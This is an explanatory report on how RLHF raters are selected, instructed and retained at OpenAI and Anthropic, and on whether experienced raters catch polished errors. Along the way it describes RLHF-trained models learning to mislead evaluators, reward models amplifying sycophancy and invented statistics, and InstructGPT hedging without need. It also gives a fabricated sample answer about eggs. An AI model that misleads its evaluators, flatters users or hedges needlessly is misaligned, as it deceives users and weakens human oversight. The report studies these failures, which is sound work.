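# Rater guidelines, training and experience in AI preference data: what the published pipelines say, and whether experienced raters are harder to fool

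## How human ratings train a model, and why the rater's experience matters

Developers of chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude pay people to judge the models' answers, and these judgments shape part of the models' behaviour. These people are called raters, though papers also call them labelers, annotators, crowdworkers or contractors. Their central task is the preference comparison, in which a rater reads a prompt (whatever the user typed) and two or more answers, then marks which answer is better. Developers collect thousands of these choices and use them to adjust the model, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

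The practice continues. In its September 2026 system card (the technical document that accompanies a release) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic lists "preference selection" among the jobs it gives to workers on data platforms.

Because raters' choices shape the model, their blind spots do too. Developers have published some details of how they select, instruct and retain raters, but the coverage is uneven. Those details bear on whether raters who have compared a model's answers for months are harder to fool than new raters, a question few experiments address directly.

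### From a comparison to a reward

Developers ask for comparisons because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes preference data as a proxy signal for that missing formula. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early demonstration with simulated robots. A person watched pairs of short video clips and picked the clip in each pair that looked more like a backflip. About 900 choices, which took less than an hour of the person's time, were enough to train the backflip. The researchers also spent two hours writing a formula for the same movement, but it produced a less elegant flip.

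For a chat model the process has three steps.

1. Raters compare answers and record their choices.
2. The developer trains a reward model, usually a language model adapted to put out a single number, to predict those choices. Its score for an answer should be higher the more likely raters are to prefer that answer.
3. The chat model answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. A penalty holds the chat model near its starting point, so that it does not drift into strange text that happens to score well.

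Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used this sequence for InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT.

The Bradley–Terry model from statistics is usually used to link scores to choices. In this model, the gap between two answers' scores determines the probability that a rater prefers one to the other. At a gap of zero, raters are equally likely to pick either answer. A gap of about 0.4 means that 60% of raters would pick the higher-scoring answer, and a gap of 2.2 means 90%. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities match the raters' choices as closely as possible.

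Raters never see most of the answers that step three rewards. The reward model scores those answers instead, and anything it has learned about truth came from the raters' choices. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) therefore distinguish whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time approves it, and what score the reward model gives it. Training raises the score, and the developer hopes that approval and correctness rise with it.

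### How a rater's mistake becomes a reward

Raters sometimes approve behavior that only looks correct. In the 2017 work, one simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object but instead held its gripper between the camera and the object. On screen this looked like a grasp, and the person watching the clips approved it. OpenAI fixed this by drawing thick lines into the scene to make depth easier to judge.

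The same thing can happen with text. Suppose a user asks how long hard-boiled eggs keep in the refrigerator. One answer reads, "About a week. Boiling takes off the coating that protects a raw egg, so boiled eggs spoil sooner." The other reads, "Great question! Hard-boiled eggs stay fresh for up to four weeks, because boiling sterilises the egg and seals the pores of its shell. In storage tests, 97.3% of boiled eggs were still safe after 28 days." Only the first answer is right, and the storage tests in the second do not exist. A rater with a minute to spend and no special knowledge of eggs may well prefer the second, which is longer and more fluent and cites a figure.

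Suppose six in ten raters prefer the wrong answer. A reward model that fits their choices exactly will score it about 0.4 higher than the right one. The effect on the chat model depends on the strength of the penalty for moving away from its original behaviour. In the idealised mathematics of *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026), training multiplies the odds of one answer over another by *e* raised to the score gap divided by the penalty's strength. With a penalty of strength 1, training multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by 1.5, which matches the raters' six-to-four preference. With a penalty of 0.1, it multiplies them by 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58, so a model that began equally likely to give either answer would almost always choose the wrong one.

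Real training only approximates this ideal, but experiments show effects in the same direction. Shapira and colleagues took prompts in which a user states a false belief, and had public reward models score 64 answers that agreed with the error and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. The researchers then generated several answers per prompt and kept the one with the top score. Generating more candidates increased agreement with the user's error on the prompts where the reward models favoured agreement, and reduced it on the others. Selection made the model more truthful where the reward favoured the truth, which is why it matters so much how well raters judge.

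Their analysis also implies that the result depends on the average strength of the raters' preference, measured in log-odds, a scale that gives lopsided votes extra weight. If the wrong answer wins 55% of the votes in nine pairs out of ten but only 1% in the tenth, the average still favours the right answer. So an error that nearly every rater catches improves the reward model a lot, while one that raters catch about half the time contributes almost nothing.

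Occasional slips, such as misreading a question or clicking the wrong button, mostly cancel out over many comparisons, so they are a smaller worry than errors that lean one way. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) examines how stressful working conditions may cause such a lean by shifting what raters reward. If a fifth of all judgments come from raters who have become 15 percentage points more likely to choose a certain kind of answer, the whole dataset shifts three points toward that kind of answer, and collecting more data under the same conditions does not remove the shift. With the penalty of 0.1 from the egg example, a three-point shift from an even split would multiply the odds by about 3.3. The paper's figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured such a shift in RLHF raters, but the arithmetic applies to any error that raters share.

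The agreement rate, the usual check on raters' work, also misses errors that raters share. It is the percentage of comparisons on which two judges choose the same answer; for InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues report about 73% among the raters who produced the training data. If every rater falls for the egg answer, the agreement rate is 100% even though every judgment is wrong. Inconsistent ratings can also mislead. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that raters' inconsistency in two RLHF datasets leaned in one direction rather than being random. Removing the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

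The damage also spreads beyond eggs, because a reward model has to score answers on subjects that no rater has touched, and surface features carry over easily from one subject to another. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, examined 2,500 comparisons from a collection that developers use to train reward models. When only one of the two answers used technical jargon, raters had chosen it 54.4% of the time, a very slight preference. The researchers then built test pairs that differed mainly in jargon and asked three people to judge each pair. Reward models trained on that collection contradicted the human majority more than half the time. The slight preference in the data is a plausible cause, though the comparison does not prove it. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) summarises similar findings for length, where the data slightly favours longer answers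 and RLHF dramatically amplifies that preference.

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) report a real case like the egg example in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They tested Anthropic's reward models on two answers to a question about how US presidential elections work. In one, the assistant admitted that it didn't know. The other explained the Electoral College fluently but gave the number of electors as 270 instead of 538. The reward models scored the fluent answer much higher. Anthropic's researchers had written that answer, so it may have been unlike anything in the training data, and the case is better evidence about the reward models than about the raters.

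### Fault tells and authorship tells

Few raters can verify everything they read, and Bai and colleagues did not expect theirs to do much fact-checking. Raters who catch errors anyway have probably learned where to look for them.

A fault tell is a recurring surface feature that signals a likely fault in an answer. One example is the 97.3% in the egg answer, an oddly exact figure with no source. Another is an invented web link, which is among the easiest to check because a rater only has to click it. Even so, Bai and colleagues report that their raters "often prefer responses that include non-functional URLs". A fault tell doesn't prove that an answer is wrong, because some exact figures are right and some dead links once worked.

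An authorship tell is a sign that a machine wrote the text, whether or not anything is wrong with it. Many people who have used a chat model will recognize "Great question!" as one.

An answer can sound machine-written and still be correct. Adding "Great question!" to the start of the correct egg answer would have that effect. The wrong answer, cut down to "four weeks, 97.3% are fine at day 28", could pass for a note from a hurried colleague, even though it still contains the suspicious figure.

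Experience could teach raters to recognise signs of machine writing or signs that an answer is faulty, but only the second skill helps them rate. In a preference comparison, both answers normally come from a model, so recognising machine writing does not tell the rater which to choose. Someone who has become very good at it may be no better at noticing that the egg advice is wrong. Evidence about detecting machine-written text should therefore be applied to rating with care.

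### Better judgment or more suspicion

A rater who rejects more flawed answers after six months than in the first week may have learned to spot flaws, or may just have become more suspicious of answers in general. To separate these explanations, psychologists who study detection tasks distinguish sensitivity, which is how well a rater tells flawed answers from sound ones, from criterion, which is how much suspicion the rater needs before marking an answer down.

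For example, a rater might review 100 answers, half of them flawed, and in the first week reject 40 of the flawed answers and 10 of the sound ones. Six months later, the rater might reject 45 flawed answers and 17 sound ones. The rater now catches more errors but also rejects more sound answers. By the standard scoring method for such tasks, sensitivity, the ability to tell flawed answers from sound ones, has not changed. Only the criterion has changed, in that the rater now needs less suspicion to reject an answer. If the later figures were 45 and 5, the rater would have become better at telling the answers apart.

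In a preference comparison the rater has to choose one answer, so the criterion is how much doubt the rater needs before passing over the more polished one. A very suspicious rater might pick the plain answer every time. That would be right in the egg example but wrong whenever the detailed answer was also the accurate one, and the reward model would learn to favour plain answers.

### Do results from newcomers carry over?

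Experiments in which trained models mislead people often use participants who are new to the rating task. In a study by Wen and colleagues, evaluators approved incorrect answers more often after the model was trained with RLHF, by 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming. The evaluators were practised readers and programmers, but they learned the rating task from warm-up examples. Developers describe a different process. Ouyang and colleagues, for instance, gave raters a screening test, onboarding and detailed written instructions.

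If trained and experienced raters catch many more errors than newcomers do, the laboratory figures overstate the problem in commercial preference data, and a developer has good reason to keep its raters. If they catch fewer, the figures understate the problem, and the developer might do better to bring in new raters regularly. Little has been published on this point. The section on crowd workers in Anthropic's September 2026 system card covers pay and workplace standards but does not mention instructions, training or length of service.

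Researchers recognise that ratings can change over time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists "annotator drift" among the common sources of error in preference data, and gives calibration tasks and periodic audits as the remedies. The entry does not specify which way raters drift, and there are three views on this.

One possibility is that experience makes raters harder to fool. Over hundreds of comparisons, a rater would see the same invented links and unsourced figures repeatedly, learn to treat them as warnings, and get better than a newcomer at telling flawed answers from sound ones.

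The opposing view is that raters habituate, meaning that they respond less to a feature the more often they see it. Someone who reads one model's prose all day would stop noticing its oddities, come to see its confident tone as normal, and be easier to fool than a fresh reader.

The remaining view is that how long a rater has worked matters less than the rater guidelines, the written instructions on what to reward and how to settle trade-offs. Even a new rater would mark the egg answer down if the guidelines ranked accuracy above polish and required a check of every figure. If they emphasized thoroughness and a friendly tone instead, an experienced rater would pass it.

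## OpenAI's summarization and InstructGPT raters: screening, onboarding and written instructions

An early OpenAI model trained on human ratings to summarise text mostly copied from it. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained GPT-2, a forerunner of ChatGPT, to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. Raters read four summaries of the same text and picked the best. After 60,000 of these choices, the model copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. It did skip greetings and other preamble, so the researchers called their models "smart copiers".

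Raters preferred the model's copied summaries to ones written by a person for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. An even cruder method, a program that outputs the first three sentences of the text, beat the trained model by 55% to 45% on Reddit posts and by 60% to 40% on news.

Part of the explanation is that copying is an easy way to be accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind. The copying model was accurate in 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained to imitate human-written summaries. In the instructions, the researchers told raters to penalise invented information but did not mention copying.

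Ziegler and colleagues also suspected that raters were taking a shortcut by mainly checking whether sentences were copied from the source. Copying is quick to spot and copied sentences are usually true, so a rater can work fast this way. That is a skill of a sort, but it ignores everything else that makes a summary good. The researchers did not measure how many raters did this or whether they picked it up with practice.

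### Why the researchers noticed late

The researchers had little direct contact with the raters. Scale AI, a company that supplies labelled data, ran the work. OpenAI gave Scale about 100 example comparisons and a few lines of instructions. Under these instructions, a good summary of a Reddit post was useful, stated the important points accurately and made sense on its own, while a bad one included information that was not in the post.

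Scale taught the task to a small group of trusted raters and collected items on which several of them agreed. It then mixed these items into its freelancers' work and removed freelancers who did badly on them. Hidden test items with known answers are called seeded items, though here the "known answer" was only what the trusted raters agreed on. The seeded summaries all came from GPT-2 before it was trained on ratings. As training changed the model's style, the real items stopped resembling the tests, so a freelancer could in principle tell them apart.

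The model was learning continuously from ratings, so by the time Scale had identified a poor rater, the reward model might already have learned from that person's choices. On Reddit posts, two researchers picked the same summary out of four 61% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. A researcher and a rater agreed less often, though the paper's figures are inconsistent, with 46% in the main text and 38% in an appendix.

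Raters' standards also shifted during the project. In an earlier version of the task, raters gave scores from 1 to 10, and the scores drifted as they adjusted to the changing model's output. Developers rarely report this kind of adaptation. The drift may have reflected a change in the raters' criterion rather than their sensitivity. OpenAI's switch to comparisons removes a shift that affects all answers equally, but it would not help if raters had stopped noticing a particular fault.

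In a separate task, on continuing stories in a cheerful tone, a programming error reversed the reward. The instructions told raters to reject sexually explicit text, so the model learned to produce only sexually explicit text. The researchers were asleep, and the raters could not stop the run. Ziegler and colleagues suggested giving raters a way to do so.

### Closer contact in the next project

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) tried to fix the rating process in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They repeated the earlier paper's diagnosis that raters had been judging something other than the quality the researchers wanted. According to OpenAI's web article on the project, *learning to summarize with human feedback*, the earlier raters had often given high ratings to summaries the researchers thought were average.

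This time OpenAI hired about 80 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and two labelling companies, Scale and Lionbridge. It paid them by the hour rather than per summary, which reduced the incentive to take shortcuts. The researchers first did many comparisons themselves and discussed disagreements with a few early raters before writing instructions for everyone else.

New raters went through paid onboarding, where they practiced and were tested on a shared set of summaries. For some items, they learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Stiennon and colleagues kept those who met a minimum threshold for speed and agreement with the researchers, but do not say what it was.

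In the main work, raters had to write down what each summary seemed to mean before they saw the original post. This exposed ambiguities that a rater who already knew the story would have missed. They then compared two summaries on a nine-point scale of confidence. Between 10% and 20% of each rater's items came from a shared pool, and the researchers could use disagreements on these items to show raters how to improve. The researchers sometimes judged items too, which is called a calibration round when both sides discuss their differences. Raters could ask questions in a shared chat room, attend office hours and sometimes talk to a researcher by video. OpenAI kept good raters for the whole project and dismissed the weakest.

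The instructions listed six qualities of a good summary, with the more important ones first: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. Although the guidelines were detailed, they gave no firm rule for trading one quality against another. The researchers expected raters to learn this on the job: "This is something you'll pick up through practice and feedback on our website."

On the comparisons that researchers had judged most heavily, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The margins of error overlap, so this difference may not be real. Across the whole training set, raters agreed with researchers an estimated 73% of the time. These figures aren't directly comparable with those from 2019, because guessing gives 50% agreement with the two summaries used in 2020 and 25% with the four used in 2019. It is easier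 to compare how far raters fell short of the agreement among researchers, which was 15 to 23 points in 2019, with no shortfall in 2020.

The reason is harder to establish, because OpenAI both trained its raters towards the researchers' judgments and removed those who did not share them, and either step would raise the figure. Stiennon and colleagues do not report how well the same raters agreed with researchers before and after training. They do report that agreement among researchers rose from 65–80% to about 95% when they discussed a comparison, so discussion alone can raise agreement.

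The researchers later dropped the data from raters with poorer agreement, but the reward model became no more accurate. Losing that data may have hurt accuracy as much as the cleaner labels helped, or those raters may have been contributing something useful.

### How much of the improvement came from the raters

The new models were much better. Raters preferred the larger model's summaries to human-written ones about 70% of the time, or 65% after a correction for length. This time the researchers were satisfied with the raters' judgments, but they had also changed several things besides the rating process.

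| | Ziegler and colleagues | Stiennon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the main models | 774 million parameters (adjustable numbers) | 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters |
| Starting point | GPT-2, with no training on summaries | a model already trained on human-written summaries |
| Collection of ratings | continuous, during training | in large batches |
| Rater's task | pick the best of four | compare two, with a confidence score |
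| Contact with raters | through Scale AI | direct, with regular feedback |

Stiennon and colleagues also filtered the Reddit posts more strictly and changed the training algorithm to use separate networks for the model and for estimating future reward.

The choice of starting model alone could account for much of the drop in copying. Ziegler and colleagues had also tried starting from a model trained on human-written summaries. With the same raters, this version copied whole sentences only 6% of the time on Reddit and 30% on news. On Reddit, the raters still preferred the version that copied heavily, by 80% to 20%.

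Comparisons that involve no trained model test the raters more cleanly. In 2019, the raters preferred the first three sentences of a Reddit post to the human-written summary 97% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues report that simple copying methods did poorly on Reddit posts with their raters. Bigger models and better algorithms cannot explain that reversal. Stricter filtering might explain some of it, since it removed posts whose human-written summary was very short or very long.

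On news articles, however, the better-trained raters of 2020 still preferred an article's first three sentences to its human-written summary, and when the researchers checked the cases by hand, they generally agreed with the raters. Some of the 2019 ratings that had looked careless were therefore probably fair judgments of poor reference summaries. The close contact with raters probably did help, but the published results do not show how much of the improvement came from it.

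According to OpenAI's article, raters still tended to prefer longer summaries, and the models came to write summaries as long as the limit allowed. In a separate test, people compared summaries with slightly edited versions meant to improve them. They chose the edited version 84.1% of the time overall, but only 76.4% of the time when the edit had made it shorter. This preference is not clearly an error, since a longer summary can cover more of the post. The larger reward model showed it more strongly, choosing the shorter edited version only 62.6% of the time.

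Stiennon and colleagues recognized that raters might change as they gained experience, a risk they called "labeler drift". To watch for it, they included the same kind of comparison in most batches, between a summary from one early model and a human-written one, and tracked how often raters chose each. The rate stayed roughly constant, which makes a large shift in the group's overall taste unlikely. But new raters joined during the project, so the average could have hidden changes in individuals. The rate could also have stayed steady if raters got better, or worse, at catching faults in both kinds of summary.

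### Choosing the InstructGPT raters

For InstructGPT, OpenAI needed raters who could judge almost any customer request, including those on sensitive subjects. Ouyang and colleagues drew candidates from Upwork and Scale AI and selected about 40 on four criteria.

1. **Flagging sensitive text.** Candidates marked prompts and answers that could provoke strong negative feelings, for instance because they were toxic, sexual or political. The researchers compared these marks with their own.
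2. **Ranking answers.** Candidates ranked several answers to the same prompt by overall quality, and the researchers again measured agreement with their own rankings.
3. **Writing answers.** Candidates answered prompts that called for tact, and the researchers graded the results from 1 to 7.
4. **Knowledge of different groups.** Candidates named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic group, and wanted a team that covered a wide range between them.

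The researchers set soft cut-offs of 75% agreement on flagging and on ranking, and 6 out of 7 for the written answers, then made the final choice by judgment. None of the four criteria directly tests whether a candidate can catch a false statement. The ranking test might do so where the researchers had checked the facts themselves, but choosing candidates who agree with the researchers can also reproduce the researchers' blind spots.

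The paper describes training in much less detail than selection. It mentions an onboarding process, detailed instructions for each task and a chat room where researchers answered questions. It does not describe the practice items or report whether raters learned why an answer was wrong. OpenAI kept the team small so that researchers could communicate closely with raters who worked full-time.

For each prompt, raters ranked between four and nine answers. Ranking four answers yields six preference comparisons and ranking nine yields 36, so one rater's opinion of the answers to a single prompt could enter the training data many times. To limit costs, usually only one person judged each comparison, so there was usually no second rater to outvote someone who fell for a polished mistake.

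The researchers revised the instructions during the project as they gave feedback, changed the rating form and found confusing or inconsistent passages. This makes the effect of experience harder to study in the data, because a difference between a rater's choices in the first month and the last could come from practice or from a new version of the instructions.

### What the instructions told raters to reward

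The excerpt printed in the paper is far more detailed than anything Anthropic gave its raters for the dataset it published the same year. In it, OpenAI asks raters to check that answers are helpful, truthful and harmless, and explains each term with examples.

A helpful answer follows the user's intention. It clearly answers the question the user meant to ask without rambling, or asks for clarification if the request is too confusing. A truthful answer is accurate and does not mislead. A summary should not add details missing from the source, and an answer should correct a false assumption in the question. For example, a model asked why Hillary Clinton went to jail should not reply that the reason is unclear. A harmless answer avoids physical, psychological and social harm, as well as damage to property or the environment. Abusive language and bad practical advice both count as harmful.

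Truthfulness and harmlessness usually take priority over helpfulness. A rater should put the more helpful answer first only if it is much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes matter such as medical or legal advice. If two answers are about equally helpful but are untruthful or harmful in different ways, the rater should give the lower rank to the one more likely to harm the user, and mark a tie if that is unclear. In borderline cases, the rater should choose the answer they would rather get from a customer assistant who was trying to help them.

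The rule gives the right result for the boiled eggs in the previous section if the rater knows the facts. The four-week answer is far less truthful than the one-week answer, so the exception for helpfulness does not apply. The excerpt offers little help to a rater who does not know how long eggs keep, because it includes no instruction to look claims up or guidance on how long to spend doing so. OpenAI did generally tell raters to skip items for which they lacked the expertise, but few people would think of egg storage as a specialist subject. A rater applying the customer-assistant test might even prefer the confident answer with a statistic in it.

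OpenAI used this order of priorities only in the final evaluation of the models. While raters were producing the data that trained InstructGPT, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness. Ouyang and colleagues explain that the reverse order would have required difficult decisions about when a model should refuse a request, which they left to later work. Because the training labels were made under a different rule, the evaluation rule is weak evidence about how strict guidelines affect preference data.

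Mostly the same team did both jobs, so raters who had spent weeks or months putting helpfulness first then had to reverse the order. The paper does not examine how fully they made the switch. In an anonymous survey, all 19 raters who replied agreed that the instructions made their task clear, but people can understand a new rule and still apply the old one out of habit.

InstructGPT became more accurate in some respects even though its training put helpfulness first. On tasks where an answer should use only information in the prompt, such as summarising a supplied text, raters found invented information in 21% of its answers, compared with 41% for the original GPT-3. Raters can also catch inventions most easily on these tasks, because they have the source in front of them.

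InstructGPT sometimes hedged unnecessarily, and the instructions to raters may have been the cause. Asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result and listed factors such as the pumpkin's size. OpenAI had told raters to reward "epistemic humility", meaning a willingness to admit uncertainty, and Ouyang and colleagues suspected that raters therefore tended to choose answers that hedged. They did not test this by changing the instruction and collecting new ratings.

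### Screened raters agreed less

OpenAI also hired a second group of raters from the same suppliers to test whether people outside the original team would like InstructGPT too. These raters did not take the screening test and produced no training data. They preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original raters did.

Surprisingly, the screened raters agreed with each other less often (72.6 ± 1.5% of the time) than the unscreened raters did (77.3 ± 1.3%). Given the margins of error, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

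Selecting raters for agreement with researchers, then training them closely, did not guarantee a more consistent group, but this does not show that screening made the ratings worse. Ouyang and colleagues do not say that the two groups judged the same answers, and some pairs are much easier to agree on than others. The groups may also have worked under different priorities, since the unscreened raters did no training work. Or the screening may have worked as intended, since a team chosen to notice harm to many groups of people could well disagree more often than a team that overlooks it.

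Agreement between raters is weak evidence of accuracy, even when they do not share their mistakes. Suppose each rater is independently right with probability *p*. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate is *p*² + (1 − *p*)². A rate of 72.6% therefore fits raters who are right 84% of the time and raters who are wrong 84% of the time equally well.

Zhang, Mille and colleagues ran into this problem in *A Needle in a Haystack*, when they recruited people to judge summaries through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Their two-stage test selected workers who agreed closely with each other. But on a subset of the data, these workers matched expert judgments less well than the researchers had expected, and the researchers concluded that the workers needed further training in correctness.

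Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether their reward models had learned only the quirks of particular raters. They split the raters who produced the training data into five groups, trained reward models on four groups and tested them on the fifth, leaving out each group in turn. The models predicted the choices of raters in the training groups 72.4% of the time, and those of raters in the group left out 69.6% of the time. The drop is small, so most of what the models learned was common to the team. All five groups had passed the same screening, read the same instructions and used the same chat room, so what the models learned would include any mistakes the whole team shared.

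### How long the raters had worked

Neither the 2020 paper nor the InstructGPT paper reports how long any individual rater worked on the project or how many items they rated, so we can only estimate averages. Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832 comparisons, or about 800 for each of their 80 or so raters. The InstructGPT reward model was trained on about 33,000 prompts, or roughly 830 for each of 40 raters. At four to nine answers per prompt, an average rater would have read between about 3,300 and 7,500 answers for this part of the work alone, which is plenty of opportunity to learn a model's habits or to stop noticing them. Some raters probably did far more than others, which these averages don't show.

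A few raters seem to have worked on both projects. Six of the 39 raters thanked by name in the InstructGPT paper are also thanked in the 2020 paper. Neither paper compares the judgments of long-serving raters with those of newcomers on the same answers.

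## Anthropic's helpful and harmless data: light instructions and a small group of regular raters

Anthropic chose raters who wrote interesting conversations, whereas OpenAI chose its InstructGPT raters partly for their agreement with researchers. Bai and colleagues mostly let the raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, because they thought human judgment was most useful where people have intuitions that are hard to write down as rules. They hoped that a large, varied dataset would be about as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked one.

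Each rater held a written conversation with a model. At every turn the model gave two answers, the rater picked one, and the conversation continued from there, typically for about four turns. In the helpfulness task, raters asked for advice or for help with any text-based job and chose the more helpful and honest answer. In the harmlessness task, called red teaming, they tried to provoke the model into behaving badly and chose the *more* harmful answer. In early trials, raters were told to choose the less harmful answer instead, but some found it confusing to provoke harm while rewarding harmless answers, which often led to errors.

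### About 20 people, most of the data

Anthropic began with US workers on Mechanical Turk who held the site's "Masters" qualification. About 20 of them produced roughly 80% of the data. The researchers read samples of their conversations and kept working with those whose writing was sophisticated and varied. They selected on writing because it was easier to check than judgment, and they guessed that people who wrote well would also judge well. They hired others through Upwork after similarly light vetting.

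The regular group eventually numbered around 30 raters, about half from Mechanical Turk and half from Upwork. The Mechanical Turk workers supplied 80–85% of the group's comparisons in a typical week. They took on more tasks, and Anthropic paid them by the task, which rewarded speed. It could pay Upwork raters by the hour. A second, larger pool of Mechanical Turk workers mainly did red teaming on a less regular schedule.

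Bai and colleagues do not report how long raters stayed or how many comparisons each one made. The helpfulness task produced about 118,000 comparisons. If 20 people made 80% of them, each would have made roughly 4,700 and read about 9,400 answers, probably more than the average InstructGPT rater read.

The red-team data was less concentrated. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) report that 324 people took part and about 50 of them made roughly 80% of the attacks. These researchers, too, left "harmful" undefined.

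### What the raters read

Raters saw a pop-up with basic instructions when they first opened the task. Anthropic told them that "lying isn't helpful" and that they should reward only answers that were both helpful and honest. The helpfulness task also linked to a page of longer instructions with worked examples.

The longer page is much more specific than the researchers' hands-off approach suggests. It lists the model's most common faults, including "making up facts, websites, and statistics". The researchers ask raters to check specific claims and to view any web links "with great suspicion", because the assistant has no internet access and very often invents sites. They also tell raters to mark down an assistant that pretends to be a person who can look something up or ask a colleague.

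One example concerns a user who has a cat, has just got a dog, and wants the two to get along. The page discusses several possible answers:

- One answer gives a link to a pet-care website. The page warns that the site is probably invented.
- Another claims that 70% of owners with several pets have this problem, and recommends always feeding the animals side by side. The page calls the advice wrong and the statistic made up.
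- A third passes on tips from "my son Cody", who supposedly helps with the family's three cats and two dogs. The page calls this dishonest, since the assistant has no son.
- The recommended answer suggests introducing the animals slowly, giving each a safe space, and seeing a professional if serious problems arise.

In a second example, a user asks what flights from Dallas to Atlanta cost. The page criticizes an answer that quotes an exact fare. It praises one that says it has no current information and then estimates a few hundred dollars, because the trip is "roughly two-thousand miles". The two cities are a little over 700 miles apart. Although the page is about catching false specifics, it does not mention this plausible mistake in a modest, well-phrased answer, and it ranks the answer above one that simply says the assistant can't search the internet.

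Regular raters also had a Slack channel, where Anthropic's staff announced tasks, gave guidance and discussed difficult cases every day. Partway through the project, the staff posted a longer message suggesting things to try, such as asking the model whether it had a family, or why it is important to include machine screws when cooking pasta, to see whether it would contradict them. For red teaming, they suggested treating factual errors, or at least confident ones, as a form of harm, so the standard for harmlessness probably shifted during the project, at least for the regular raters.

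### Why Anthropic gave up on scoring its raters

Bai and colleagues later judged about 320 comparisons themselves and agreed with the raters only about 63% of the time, a figure they call poor. It is well below the 73–77% that OpenAI reported for its summarization raters. They also suspected that the sample was unrepresentative, because the reward model did several points worse on it than on the full test set.

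This figure alone doesn't establish how accurate the raters were. If the researchers were always right, the raters were right 63% of the time, but if both groups were equally accurate and made independent mistakes, each was right about 75% of the time. Some of the disagreement must also come from the data itself. For *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (2024), three lab members with experience of RLHF relabelled 160 pairs from Anthropic's data, again using their own ideas of helpful and harmless. They agreed with each other only moderately (0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and they labelled a quarter of the pairs "both are bad". *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), an audit of the same data, attributes some of the data's problems to a failure to work out what harmlessness means.

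OpenAI had scored its summarization raters against the researchers' own answers on shared items, but Bai and colleagues did not find this workable for Anthropic's raters. OpenAI's raters could all judge summaries of the same posts, whereas each of Anthropic's raters wrote half of the conversation, so the difficulty of the choices depended on what that rater chose to discuss.

Anthropic also tried peer review, in which raters judged each other's comparisons and conversations. Raters who brought up difficult subjects often got lower agreement scores, because choosing between two sophisticated answers is harder. A rater could have improved their score by asking easier questions. Anthropic replaced its models frequently, so scores from different weeks were hard to compare.

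Finally, the researchers considered scoring raters on how well they reviewed other people's conversations. These scores were a poor match for the researchers' own spot checks of writing quality. This casts some doubt on the idea that good writers are good judges, although the review scores may have been too noisy to show a connection.

Other developers have used label checks successfully on more uniform tasks. For *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset about the safety of answers, a labelling company required at least 90% agreement on inspected batches, and agreement rose from 60–70% to 88–92% over two months. The raters were gaining practice and being corrected over the same period, so the rise cannot be credited to experience alone.

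Anthropic's loose approach still produced a useful reward model. The largest model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the raters did, because individual raters' mistakes mostly cancel out in training. On a separate set of test comparisons, the Electoral College answer was one of three on which the reward model made the same kind of confident error.

### The dead links

The longer instructions warned raters about invented websites and asked them to check facts. This makes it harder to explain why raters often preferred answers with dead links and why the researchers expected little fact-checking. Bai and colleagues mention both in a single sentence, without a count or a breakdown by rater or date.

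Suppose a rater with the dog and the cat chooses the answer that links to the invented pet-care site over one with plain, sound advice.

**The rater may not have seen the warning.** It was on a separate page, and Bai and colleagues do not report how many people opened that page or when Anthropic wrote the warning, so some of the choices could be older than the warning. Regulars were in daily contact with staff, which makes it more likely that they had heard of the problem, but the paper does not describe any Slack discussion of links.

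**The rater may have known about invented links but not stopped to check this one.** Ganguli and colleagues report that their Mechanical Turk workers could complete at least two sets of five conversations an hour, for $7.50 to $9.50 a set. At four turns per conversation, that leaves a minute and a half or less to write a message, read two answers and choose between them. Helpfulness conversations may have run more slowly, but the regulars on Mechanical Turk had the same reason to hurry.

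The longer page advised raters to distrust every link, which takes no time, so the time needed to check links cannot fully explain why a rater who accepted that advice would reward a dead one. Such a rater would have to think that this particular link might be real, which is not unreasonable, because models sometimes reproduce genuine addresses from their training text. If time was the main obstacle, raters paid by the hour should have rewarded fewer dead links than those paid by the task, but Bai and colleagues do not compare the two groups.

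The rater may have suspected the link and liked the answer anyway, perhaps because it was friendlier or more detailed. The published instructions do not specify how much an invented link should count against an otherwise good answer. Under those instructions, raters press a button near the middle of the scale when two answers are equally good or bad, especially if both have serious problems, and Anthropic discarded the weakest preferences. Raters therefore did not have to strongly favor the less bad of two fabricated answers.

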